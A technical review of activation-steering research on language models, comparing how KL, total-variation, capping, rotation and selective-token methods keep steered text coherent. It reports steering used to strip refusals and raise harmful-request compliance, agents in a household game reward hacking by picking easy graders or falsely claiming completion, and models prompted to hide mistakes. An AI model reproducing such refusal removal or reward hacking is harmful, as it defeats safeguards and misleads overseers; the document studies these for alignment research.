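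A refusal vector causes the opposite problem by making a model reject harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Aravindan and colleagues therefore reversed the two sets to get a vector that makes the model match its refusal-steered behaviour on harmful prompts and its unsteered behaviour on benign ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, rated the free-text answers to benign prompts for compliance.

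| Model and vector | Full compliance, benign | Compliance, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unsteered | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| Qwen, re-optimised | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama, unsteered | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Llama, refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Llama, re-optimised | 41.0% | 20.3% |

Qwen regained all its compliance with benign requests but kept only about a quarter of the safety improvement. Llama was roughly halfway between the unsteered and refusal-steered models on both measures. Scaling down the original refusal vector might have the same effect, but the researchers don't report that comparison, so the Llama result is weak evidence that the two-part objective found a more selective direction.

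Matching the unsteered model can also undo a change the developer wanted. Aravindan and colleagues give the example of a vector that makes a model answer in another language. Refusals should then be in that language too, but the penalty on harmful prompts would pull them back towards English.

### Keeping a trained change narrow

A developer can use the same design to avoid emergent misalignment when training a model on narrow data, such as insecure code. The target loss is computed on the narrow data, and a KL penalty on unrelated prompts discourages broader changes. If the penalty works, the model learns the narrow behaviour and otherwise behaves as before.

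But a low penalty could also mean that the model has learned very little. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes an evaluation that can distinguish these outcomes. It trains models on four narrow datasets (code, legal, medical and security), using different methods to limit how much the model changes. It then tests for misalignment on general questions, tests whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour, and separately trains on harmless data to see whether the limits impede learning in general. A steering penalty needs the same three tests. KL-then-steer included a version of the second test, since jailbreak success showed whether the vectors still worked.

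A further test is to train with the penalty until the change is narrow, then remove the penalty and continue training on the same data. If the change stays narrow, the narrow solution is also stable under the target loss alone. If the change spreads, the target loss favours the broad solution, and the penalty would have to remain in place for as long as training continued.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for the second possibility. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to reach solutions with less broad misalignment, but found no strong runs that had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This doesn't show what would happen to a model whose misalignment was already narrow, and one task can't establish a general rule.

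A finished steering vector can't drift when the penalty is removed, because nobody continues to optimise it. The danger is using it at strengths not used in training, where the penalty, like a target loss, did not apply. OPIUM uses one fixed strength, whereas KL-then-steer varies it at random, which should help within the range it covers.

### Preference objectives with a reference model

Other methods build the unsteered model into the target loss itself. In BiPO (bi-directional preference optimisation), which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, introduced, each training example has a question q, a response r_T that shows the target behaviour and a response r_O that shows the opposite. The loss for each example is

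−log σ(β × m)

m = log(p_v(r_T | q)/p₀(r_T | q)) − log(p_v(r_O | q)/p₀(r_O | q))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The margin m measures how much the vector has improved the odds of the target response over its opposite, compared with the unsteered model. In half of the training steps, on average, the optimiser subtracts the vector and swaps the two responses, so that a single vector works in both directions.

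BiPO takes its loss from DPO. DPO rearranges the earlier formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty to express the reward as β × log(p/p_ref) plus a constant, then fits this implied reward to the preferences. The KL penalty is therefore implicit, and BiPO's link to it is looser than DPO's because a single vector can't produce every distribution over responses.

In practice, the reference model limits drift mainly by making the loss flatten as m grows. With β = 0.1, the value used in the BiPO experiments, an improvement of 50 nats in m reduces the slope of the loss to about 1% of its initial value, which leaves little gradient to increase m further. A larger β flattens the loss sooner.

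The margin doesn't control where the probability goes, though. Suppose the vector makes the target response 10 nats less likely and the opposite response 50 nats less likely. The margin is 40 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, although both responses have become much rarer. That probability could have moved to sensible text or to nonsense. BiPO has no separate penalty on a set B of unrelated prompts, which would distinguish the two cases.

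BiPO steered strongly in its original tests. On 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, adding the vector raised the requests' success rate from 0% to 73%, while a contrastive vector had no effect. When the requests carried text designed to defeat refusals, subtracting the BiPO vector reduced their success rate from 16% to 0%. GPT-4 judged free text for the target behaviour but not for fluency. The team checked general ability on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy stayed between 45.4% and 46.0% at strengths of −1 and 1, compared with 45.9% unsteered. They also show examples at strengths of −2 and 2, which the MMLU check doesn't cover. They kept β fixed, so the experiments don't show what the reference contributes.

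In a later Google DeepMind project, described in *Steering Gemini using BiPO vectors*, Turner, Kurzeja and colleagues (2025) raised scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark by more than 10% in the first versions of Gemini 1.5 while mostly retaining capabilities. Prompting worked so much better in the next versions that the vectors no longer beat it, and the team ended the project. They also doubt that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. If it doesn't, the higher scores could be a case of gaming the objective.

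### Removing the reference model

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that a reference model hinders steering when the wanted behaviour is unusual. Their example is steering a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when it answers programming questions. The unsteered model assigns a very low probability to such answers.

The BiPO formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the answer with the bridge starts out 60 nats less likely than the ordinary answer. BiPO's loss rewards improvement over that starting point, so after an improvement of 50 nats the loss has almost flattened, even though the answer with the bridge is still 10 nats less likely than the ordinary one.

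Wu and colleagues propose RePS (reference-free preference steering), which compares the two responses under the steered model alone. For positive steering it maximises log σ(Δ), with

Δ = w × (mean log-probability per token of the steered response) − (mean log-probability per token of the original response)

The weight w is the unsteered model's log-probability for the original response minus its log-probability for the steered response, in nats, with a minimum of 1. The unsteered model therefore still affects the objective, but in the opposite way to a penalty, because the less likely the steered response is under that model, the more strongly the objective favours raising its probability. In the bridge example, w is 60. If the original response has an NLL of 3 nats per token under steering, Δ reaches zero only when the steered response has an NLL of 0.05 nats per token, or a probability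 of about 95% per token. This is a strong incentive to reproduce the training text, and the formula has no term that protects fluency on other prompts.

For suppression, RePS removes the part of an activation that points along the vector and trains the model to prefer the original response once that part is removed. BiPO instead subtracts the vector, on the assumption that this will produce the opposite behaviour.

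Wu and colleagues compared the methods on AxBench, a steering benchmark with hundreds of concepts. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it sharply. For example, an answer with 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 0.2 for fluency gets 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.4. The scores below are for steering vectors at the earlier of the two layers tested in each Gemma 2 model. "Plain likelihood" means an objective that only increases the probability of the steered response.

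| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Plain likelihood | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |

RePS scored much higher than BiPO, and since the score includes fluency, its outputs can't have been mostly broken text. But most of the gain came from switching to plain likelihood, which uses no reference model or preference pairs. On the larger Gemma 3 models, RePS scored only slightly higher than plain likelihood (1.230 against 1.219 at 12B, and 1.269 against 1.228 at 27B). Prompting scored about 1.5 on both.

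These results don't isolate the effect of the reference model either, because RePS also averages over tokens, weights the responses differently and treats suppression separately. BiPO may well have been poorly tuned too. Wu and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08 for the Gemma 2 vectors, at least 80 times the 0.0005 in the original BiPO experiments, and BiPO scored below a simple difference of averages, the reverse of the original finding. Wu and colleagues' preferred explanation is also plausible, because the concepts in AxBench have nothing to do with the questions. The overall score can't be used to separate the two explanations, as weak steering and broken text both lower it.

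A cleaner experiment would keep the RePS objective, add back only the reference terms, and report concept use and fluency separately across a range of strengths. Wu and colleagues come closest to checking for gaming in their suppression tests, where they used programs instead of a judge model to detect 20 concepts with fixed rules, so fluent text could not be mistaken for compliance with the rule. When users told the 12B model to ignore its instructions, the RePS vector scored 0.870 for suppression, compared with 0.427 for the better of two prompts. The vector achieved this without a penalty for departing from the unsteered model, but the same test could show whether adding one would preserve fluency or only weaken the suppression.

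## Experiments that limit activations or steer selectively

Some methods limit how much steering changes the activations, or edit only some of them, instead of penalising changes in the model's predictions. The text should remain coherent if the edited activations stay within the range that later layers received in training, or if most activations stay unedited.

### Rotation at constant length

Most current language models rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and feed-forward step, so these steps respond mainly to the activation's direction. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) therefore propose rotating an activation without changing its length, or norm.

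They turn it within a plane that they fix in advance. The plane has two perpendicular axes of length one. The first, b₁, is the direction for the behaviour, computed as a difference of averages. The second, b₂, captures how that direction varies between layers. If r is the length of the part of h that lies in the plane, turning that part to an angle θ from b₁ gives

new h = h − (part of h in the plane) + r × (cos θ × b₁ + sin θ × b₂)

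The part of h outside the plane doesn't change, and the part inside keeps its length, so the whole activation keeps its length and can't move further than 2r. *Selective Steering* (2026) claims that this formula distorts the norm at most angles, but that isn't true when r is the length of the in-plane part, as in Vu and Nguyen's algorithm.

Keeping an activation's length constant doesn't prevent excessive steering, though. Suppose an activation of length 10 is at right angles to a steering vector of length one. Adding the vector at strength 10 leaves the activation 45 degrees from the vector, and adding it at strength 100 leaves it 5.7 degrees away. Once the model has rescaled the result, the second addition is the same as a rotation of about 84 degrees. Rotating by too large an angle can therefore steer the model excessively, just as adding the vector at too high a strength can.

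The choice of plane also matters. Vu and Nguyen steered six models between refusal and compliance, in steps of 10 degrees around the full circle. They compared their fixed plane with the plane containing both the activation and the behaviour direction, where ordinary vector addition moves the activation. The table shows mean perplexity under the unsteered model across all angles, with the maximum in brackets.

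| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Plane through the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

The difference likely comes from how much of the activation each version changes. Norm preservation can't explain it, because both versions preserve the norm. In the second version, the whole activation lies in the plane, so rotating it to zero degrees replaces it with a multiple of the behaviour direction and erases everything else it encoded about the prompt. In the fixed plane, the same rotation changes only two coordinates out of several thousand. Scores on general benchmarks fit this explanation. In the second version,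 they fell for most angles but came close to the unsteered level near 90 degrees, where rotation only removes the behaviour direction.

Average perplexity is harder to interpret than peak perplexity. Llama 3.2 3B had a lower average in the plane through the activation, and most of the fixed-plane averages are below the unsteered level. Vu and Nguyen suggest that the models assign higher probability to harmful answers than to refusals, so perplexity falls when steering produces compliance. Repetitive text would also lower perplexity.

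They also found rotation and carefully tuned addition about equally effective at overcoming refusals. On Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, one classifier judged 87.5% of answers harmful with either method. This test used the plane through the activation, so the figures don't show whether rotation in the fixed plane is as effective as addition while keeping perplexity lower. Rotation has a clearer advantage in tuning, because a developer chooses one angle between 0 and 360 degrees instead of an unbounded strength for each layer.

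*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) treats an activation's angle and norm as separate settings. It finds that keeping the norm strictly constant can sharply raise perplexity and reduce capability when the rotation is large. At an angular strength of 0.7, a norm setting of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every split of the data. The paper suggests that representing a strong concept without increasing the norm may leave less room for other information.

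For example, suppose an activation of length 10 contains almost nothing of the target concept. Rotating it to 45 degrees from the concept direction leaves a component of 7.1 along that direction and 7.1 for everything else, which therefore shrinks by 29%. If the activation's length may grow to 12, each component is 8.5 and everything else shrinks by only 15%. The next rescaling step removes the extra length, so if the edit is to the residual stream, any benefit must come from how the longer activation combines with what later layers add to it.

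### Limits on distance from normal activations

Activation capping, which Meek and colleagues used on their coding agent, limits a single component of the activation. Let v be a steering vector of length one, ρ the component of h along v, and c a threshold. To keep the component from falling below c, the developer applies

new h = h + max(0, c − ρ) × v

An activation already above the threshold c doesn't change, and any other activation rises only to c. The developer can reverse the signs to impose a maximum instead. Capping should preserve coherence if c lies within the range that the model normally produces, but the formula doesn't ensure this.

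Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) give an example of a badly chosen threshold in *In-Distribution Steering*. They compared their method with an earlier one, MERA, and the formula they used for MERA is a cap of this kind. They set its threshold on a spam-detection task and reused it elsewhere. When they used MERA to steer Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, perplexity reached 27.5, compared with 6.0 for a constant steering strength of 1.5. Gemma 2 2B answered one request with repeated word fragments.

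Their own method also sets the strength separately for each activation, but limits its distance from a whole set of normal ones. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the wanted behaviour. Principal component analysis reduces these to the directions that account for 40% of their variance. The distance from the centre of the set is a Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in units of its own spread, so a given step counts for more where activations rarely vary. The limit ε is the distance that 95% of the examples fall within. For an activation h, the rule is

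choose the largest s such that distance(h + s·v) ≤ ε

This is a quadratic inequality in s, so it has an exact solution and needs no search. If no strength brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the strength that brings it closest.

Suppose that two directions remain after the reduction. Normal activations are centred on (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first direction and 2 in the second. The limit is 2, and the steering vector is (1, 0). For an activation at (0, 2), the squared distance after steering is (s − 4)² + (2/2)². Setting this equal to 2² gives s = 4 ± 1.73, and the rule takes the larger value, 5.73. The same calculation for other activations gives:

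| Activation before steering | Strength | Activation after steering | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 5.73 | (5.73, 2) | 2 |
| (3, 2) | 2.73 | (5.73, 2) | 2 |
| (7, 2) | −1.27 | (5.73, 2) | 2 |
| (0, 6) | 4 | (4, 6) | 3 |

The rule pulls back the third activation, which had already gone too far, whereas a constant strength of 4 would have pushed it to (11, 2), at a distance of 7.1. The fourth activation is too far out in the second direction for this vector to bring it inside, so the rule leaves it beyond the limit. The rule also moves every activation it can to the far edge of the normal region, even one that started at the centre. Each edited activation may be acceptable by itself, but a text in which all of them lie at the edge is not typical.

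Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, steering at every layer where the vector separated the two kinds of prompt well. They asked GPT-4.1 whether the answers showed the target behaviour. Their steering score is the share of failures that steering corrected, or a negative number if steering reduced the behaviour. These are averages over the six models and three open-ended tasks:

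| Method | Steering score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Constant strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Constant strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |

In-Distribution Steering had much more effect than either constant strength, at slightly higher perplexity. But when the aim was to change refusals, a constant strength of 1 did almost as well (0.84, compared with 0.86) and had lower perplexity in all six models. The researchers tried only two constant strengths, so a better-tuned one might close some of the gap, and they give no perplexity for unsteered text. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, loosening the distance limit slightly improved steering, which suggests that the limit restrains the intervention.

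### Steering only tokens that fail a test

Constant steering also edits tokens that need no correction. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) decide token by token whether to steer. They used system prompts to tell Llama 3.3 70B to hide a mistake it had made or to be dismissive towards distressed users, and tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering.

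They trained a logistic regression classifier on activations from good and bad answers. The classifier supplies a steering direction and a boundary m between the two kinds of activation. If a token's component along the direction, ρ, is above m, the method leaves the token alone. Otherwise it uses one of two rules. Steer-to-target moves the component to a fixed value beyond the boundary. Steer-to-mirror moves it by 2α(m − ρ), where α is the strength, so a token further below the boundary gets a larger push.

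Suppose m is 2 and the target is 6. Steer-to-target moves components of −4 and 1 to 6, and leaves a component of 3 unchanged. Steer-to-mirror, with α = 1, moves −4 to 8 and 1 to 3. A token whose component is just below m therefore moves almost 4 units under steer-to-target but barely moves under steer-to-mirror.

A judge model scored trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100. These are the results when the methods could edit both the prompt and the answer:

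| Setting | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt, unsteered | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious system prompt, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Constant steering of every token | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Steer-to-target | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Steer-to-mirror | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Selective steering made answers more coherent for compassion, though its effect was slightly weaker, and it did not improve coherence for honesty. The researchers had chosen each method's layer and strength using a coherence cut-off of 90% of the coherence under the good system prompt, so large differences in coherence were unlikely to appear in this table.

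The methods differed more clearly in other tests. Constant steering lowered scores on all three general benchmarks, while steer-to-mirror preserved them best. In ten-turn conversations with a distressed user, coherence declined under constant steering but held steady under both selective methods. Constant steering also produced the most repetition between turns. At high strengths, it lengthened compassionate answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

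The boundary doesn't always exclude text that needs no steering. Steer-to-target reduced Llama's general ability when the target trait was honesty, because activations from ordinary benchmark questions fell below the boundary or close to it. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers, so nothing in its training ensured that neutral text would fall on the honest side. Steer-to-mirror reduced general ability less, presumably because it barely moves tokens near the boundary.

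These methods also don't keep the steered tokens within a normal range. At the best setting for honesty, the target was 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. This figure overstates how abnormal the target is, because the standard deviation comes from activations averaged over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. The best steer-to-mirror setting moved each failing token seven times as far past the boundary as it had been short of it. Since the pushes are large, the benefit seems to come from leaving other tokens alone.

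### Steering a few prompt tokens

When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens of the answer, honesty fell from 75 to 38 with constant steering and from 77 to 42 with steer-to-target. Much of the effect on honesty evidently came from editing the prompt. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) instead steer only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and make no edits while the model writes its answer. Steering still affects the answer because the model's attention steps keep using what it stored about those four tokens.

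Unlike the others in this section, this experiment used vectors trained by gradient descent. The researchers trained the direction and strength together, applying the edit only to the four chosen tokens. They compared these vectors with ones trained the same way but applied to every token of the prompt and answer. On AxBench, the four-token vectors scored higher overall on Gemma 2 2B (0.803 against 0.769), Gemma 2 9B (0.905 against 0.886) and Qwen 2.5 32B (1.102 against 0.982).

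The difference was much larger on arithmetic problems. The steering scores below are AxBench overall scores for the answers to those problems.

| Model | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, every token | Accuracy, four tokens | Steering score, every token | Steering score, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0% | 5.6% | 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0% | 4.2% | 66.8% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
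| Qwen 2.5 32B | 97.0% | 6.9% | 79.2% | 0.90 | 1.08 |

Steering every token almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. On the two Gemma models, four-token steering preserved more accuracy but steered less well, perhaps because four edited tokens had less influence in prompts of about a thousand tokens. Some of the preserved accuracy may reflect this weaker steering. On Qwen, four-token steering did better on both measures, which is better evidence for limiting steering to a few tokens. Reducing the strength of the ordinary vectors to 80% or 50% didn't achieve as good a balance between benchmark accuracy and resistance to prompts that tried to suppress the concept.

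Confining the edit to the prompt wasn't enough by itself to preserve output quality. In a smaller experiment, vectors trained to edit every prompt token reached the highest concept scores but lower overall scores than the four-token version (0.88 against 1.16 on Qwen). With more tokens to edit, optimisation inserted more of the concept but reduced relevance or fluency.

Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better on the arithmetic problems. It kept accuracy between 61% and 93%, and its steering scores were higher on all three models. But prompting was the weakest method when instructions told the model to avoid the concept.

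### Steering an agent when a risk score is high

A developer can also wait to steer an agent until it seems likely to misbehave. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested this with agents in a text-based household game. They added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. They had also fine-tuned copies of each model on different mixtures of harmless data and examples of task reward hacking.

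A classifier reads the model's activations and gives each token a reward-hacking score between 0 and 1. The researchers subtract a reward-hacking direction from the activations, either all the time or only when a score passes a threshold. Conditional steering should preserve coherence because the agent runs unedited at most steps.

Always-on steering worked in the cases Wilhelm and Kao selected. At a strength of 0.25, it lowered the score that Qwen agents earned by cheating without completing the task. The reductions were 0.8, 2.0 and 2.2 points for three training mixtures. Wilhelm and Kao give no matching figures for the gated version, which they describe as more selective and "not uniformly effective". They also don't measure coherence, so the experiment doesn't show whether gating helped keep the text coherent.

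The monitoring results suggest why a gate might do poorly. The Qwen model trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.966, but chose the easy grader in 1% of steps. A model trained on a mixture averaged 0.894 and chose it in 22.5% of steps. A gate that applies a threshold to this score would therefore keep steering the first model, even though it seldom cheated.

Cheating was also rare overall, occurring in 184 of 7,322 next steps. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps by activation features caught 68% of these cases. Adding the entropy of the model's predictions improved the overall ranking of risks but caught slightly fewer cases at the 20% level. A gate using activation features alone would steer about 1,460 steps to catch 125 cases, or roughly twelve steps per case caught, and would miss the other 59. It would still leave four-fifths of the steps unedited, but it would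 be a weak defence if one successful cheat did serious harm.

### What an optimiser could exploit

These methods limit the edit or where it applies, but they do not limit its effect on the text. A small edit can change the one token that decides whether an answer is honest, and a large one may make no noticeable difference. Developers still need to test the text and the behaviour, even when every activation is within its limit.

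The results for rotation, In-Distribution Steering and token-by-token steering also come from directions computed from examples. An optimiser could search for directions that the limit doesn't cover. In-Distribution Steering, for instance, ignores directions that account for 60% of the variance. This does little harm if the steering vector lies mostly in the directions it keeps, which is plausible for a vector computed as a difference between averages.

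An optimised vector might lie almost entirely outside the directions that the analysis keeps. Suppose the vector in the worked example has a component of 0.1 along the first direction and 0.995 along a discarded direction. Bringing the activation at (0, 2) to the same edge now takes a strength of 57.3 instead of 5.73. The activation moves by 57 in the discarded direction, but the measured distance is still exactly 2. The rule would then amplify the vector because the distance measure excludes most of its effect. Keeping more directions would reduce the problem, but Vogels and colleagues found that steering became less effective when they kept much more than 42% of the variance, because distances are harder to estimate in many dimensions.

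A classifier boundary has a similar weakness, because an optimiser rewarded for moving activations across it could find a vector that satisfies the classifier without changing the model's behaviour, as the bird vector did with the activation oracle. With rotation, the optimiser can still choose the plane, and Vu and Nguyen's comparison shows that a bad choice can produce very high perplexity even though the activation's length stays constant.

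Limits of this kind can be part of training. Meek and colleagues trained some of their vectors through a cap. Bao and colleagues trained theirs with the edit confined to a few tokens, but did not limit the strength their optimiser could learn. A direct test would be to train one vector with a distance limit active at every step and another without it, then compare degenerate output at strengths that change the target behaviour equally.

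## The honesty-steering study in which several penalties failed

Clark's study of AntiPaSTO, the honesty adapter introduced earlier, comes close to such a comparison. Clark trained the adapter by gradient descent, both with and without a likelihood constraint in the loss. Clark had also tried several simpler penalties and abandoned them because they failed. Developers seldom publish such failures, so the account is useful, but Clark gives no figures for them.

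### Prompts that differ by one word

The training data are 800 pairs of short prompts built from templates. One pair might ask for the capital of France, with one prompt beginning "You are honest" and the other "You are dishonest". Clark compares the model's activations at the end of each prompt, before it writes anything, and finds them about 95% identical. If the model would then write "Paris" after one prompt and "Berlin" after the other, Clark argues, the remaining difference must contain whatever determines the answer. That information could lie anywhere in the prompt, because the model also uses earlier tokens, such as "dishonest", through attention, but Clark assumes for simplicity that it is concentrated in the last token.

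The only human judgement in the training data is the choice of the two words. Nobody labels any answer as honest, and the optimiser has no information about whether a coefficient of +1 or −1 should correspond to honesty. After training, Clark uses a small validation set to find out which one does.

### The loss and the shortcut

Let d be the difference between the activations for the honest and dishonest prompts in the unsteered model. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in that difference at coefficients +1 and −1. The main part of the loss is built on the score

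a = cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d) × c

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when the changes stray outside a small set of directions, or subspace, chosen in advance. The best possible score is −1. The adapter gets it when one setting widens the difference, the other narrows or reverses it, and neither does anything else.

An adapter that moved both activations by the same amount would score nothing, even if it made every answer honest, because the difference between them would not change. The loss favours a model that reacts more strongly to the word "honest" at one setting and less strongly at the other. Only a test on questions without that word can show whether this amounts to control over honesty.

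The score uses cosines, which ignore size, so the optimiser can't improve it simply by scaling up the changes. A simpler objective would minimise the dot product of the two changes, which is negative when they point in opposite directions. Clark found that the optimiser could do well on this objective by pushing the honest and dishonest activations apart without limit along a dimension that the model wasn't using. For example, suppose that d is (1, 0), that the model doesn't use the second dimension, and that the chosen subspace contains only the first. Changes of (0, k) and (0, −k) lie outside the subspace and don't affect the model's output, but their dot product is −k², which falls without limit as k grows.

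| δ₊ | δ₋ | Dot product | Score a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | −0.25 | −1 |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0.5, 50) | (−0.5, −50) | −2,500 | almost 0 |
| (0.001, 0) | (−0.001, 0) | −0.000001 | −1 |

An optimiser minimising the dot product would choose the huge push along the unused dimension, which scores ten thousand times better than the useful change in the top row. Under Clark's score, the same push gains almost nothing. But a change too small to affect any answer gets the best possible score, as the bottom row shows, so another part of the loss has to make the adapter change behaviour.

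It isn't clear that a penalty on the model's predictions could block this shortcut. If later layers ignore the dimension, moving along it changes no prediction, so NLL, KL and TV don't change either. The penalties react only once the push is large enough to disturb the rescaling step before each layer. For example, if an activation of length 10 gains 50 in an unused dimension, its length becomes about 51, and rescaling shrinks its useful part to about a fifth of its former size. The predictions then change, and any of the three measures could detect it. The normalised score and the choice of subspace act on the shortcut much more directly.

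### What Clark tried first

Clark reports that simple penalties on NLL or perplexity failed, and that neither NLL combined with entropy nor KL divergence was enough. The constraint tended to be either so strong that it interfered with learning or weak enough for the optimiser to exploit. Clark doesn't give the scores, penalty weights, number of runs, direction of the KL or version of the loss used for these attempts, and includes no examples of the resulting text. It is therefore unclear whether KL failed at every reasonable weight or only at the few that Clark tried.

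The failure of NLL is plausible. AntiPaSTO generates no text during training, so a likelihood penalty has to use fixed text, and it then depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in that text. Suppose the unsteered model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5 and two sensible alternatives 0.3 and 0.2. The adapter could leave the actual token at 0.5 and give the 0.3 and 0.2 to two nonsense tokens instead. The NLL would stay at 0.69 nats, and the entropy would stay at 1.03 nats because it depends on the probabilities and not on which tokens have them. A penalty on both would not increase, even though the model would now choose a nonsense token half the time.

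KL doesn't have this weakness, because it is very large in either direction if the nonsense tokens had almost no probability before. Clark gives a different reason for preferring TV, which is that KL penalises changes to the probabilities of unlikely tokens very little, and many such changes can add up to a large shift.

This argument is partly right, but it doesn't favour Clark's TV constraint. KL penalises small changes only lightly because its penalty grows roughly with the square of the change. Moving 0.01 of probability between two common tokens adds only about 0.0002 nats. But the TV constraint doesn't penalise such a move at all, since it allows a shift of at least 0.095 at every token. That allowance also covers rare tokens, which KL protects much better, as explained earlier. The adapter could therefore raise a nonsense token from almost zero probability to 9% without any penalty.

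KL has also worked elsewhere, for example in the training that made Llama 2 more tolerant of steering. That loss contained only the KL term, so the optimiser could not sacrifice KL to improve a second objective. Clark's experience suggests that KL is harder to use alongside an objective that the optimiser can inflate, but the evidence is weak without figures.

### The total variation barrier

The constraint that Clark settled on has three parts, which are a limit for each token, a penalty beyond that limit, and a rule for combining tokens. Clark computes the limit, or budget, from the unsteered model's entropy H at that token:

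θ = 0.3 × √(H + 0.1)

The added 0.1 keeps the budget above zero where the unsteered model is certain. Clark uses entropy because formatting and other predictable tokens should hardly change, while tokens with many reasonable alternatives need room to vary. The optimiser can't loosen the budget by making the model less certain, because the entropy comes from the unsteered model and the loss treats it as a constant.

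If the total variation distance at a token is within θ, the penalty is zero. Beyond it, the penalty is

φ = −λ log(1 − (TV − θ)/(1 − θ))

which simplifies to λ log((1 − θ)/(1 − TV)). It starts from zero at the budget and goes to infinity as TV approaches 1, the point where the steered and unsteered models have no possible tokens in common. The last column below gives the penalty in units of λ.

| Entropy (nats) | Budget θ | Penalty at a TV of 0.7 |
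|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.232 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.607 | 0.27 |

Clark calls this a hard log barrier, but unlike a standard one, it lets the optimiser exceed the limit for a finite penalty. At a token where the unsteered model is certain, going from the budget of 0.095 to a TV of 0.5 adds only 0.59λ to the penalty. The design is still safer here than it would be with an unlimited score, because the score a can't go below −1, so a large enough λ makes the penalty for a big violation outweigh any improvement in the score.

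The budgets are loose. At an entropy of 2 nats, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely tokens, the adapter can move 43% of the probability to any other tokens. The barrier does not measure whether those tokens make sense.

To combine the tokens, Clark uses a formula known as LogSumExp instead of a plain average:

B = τ × log((1/N) × Σ exp(φ/τ))

With a large τ, this is close to the average penalty. As τ gets smaller, it approaches the penalty at the worst token. Suppose the unsteered model predicts all 100 tokens of a text with near certainty, and the adapter changes only one of these predictions, cutting the expected token's probability from 1 to 0.5. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the total depends far more on the combining rule than on the measure. The KL here is that of the unsteered distribution from the steered one, treated as a penalty with no budget.

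| Measure | Plain average | LogSumExp |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.007 | 0.24 |
| TV barrier | 0.006 | 0.16 |

The bad token would barely affect an averaged penalty, whichever measure was used. LogSumExp penalises it about thirty times as heavily. If Clark's earlier KL penalty was an ordinary average, the averaging alone could explain why it failed.

### Defences outside the barrier

Clark calculates the main score in an eight-dimensional subspace. Each direction in it must distinguish honest from dishonest prompts, be one the adapter can affect, and belong to what Clark calls suppressed activity, which middle layers write into the residual stream but which doesn't reach the output. Clark hopes this activity reflects what the model has computed but doesn't express. Movement outside the subspace lowers c, so the unused-dimension shortcut brings no benefit.

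The condition about suppressed activity concentrates the score on directions with little direct effect on the next token, so the optimiser might improve the score without changing what the model writes. The bird vector, for example, satisfied an activation oracle but did not make the model write about birds.

An ordering constraint connects the score to the model's predictions. Let g be the log-probability of the preferred completion minus that of the other. Relative to the unsteered model, one coefficient must raise g and the other must lower it, each by a margin that grows with entropy. If both move g in the same direction, a squared hinge penalises the adapter. But the constraint doesn't require the model's preference to flip. If g is −3 without steering, values of −2 at one coefficient and −4 at the other satisfy the ordering, although the model prefers the same completion throughout.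 Clark ran into this when evaluating adapters by changes in log-probability. The steered model often just favoured its original answer more strongly, so Clark switched to counting answers that flipped between yes and no.

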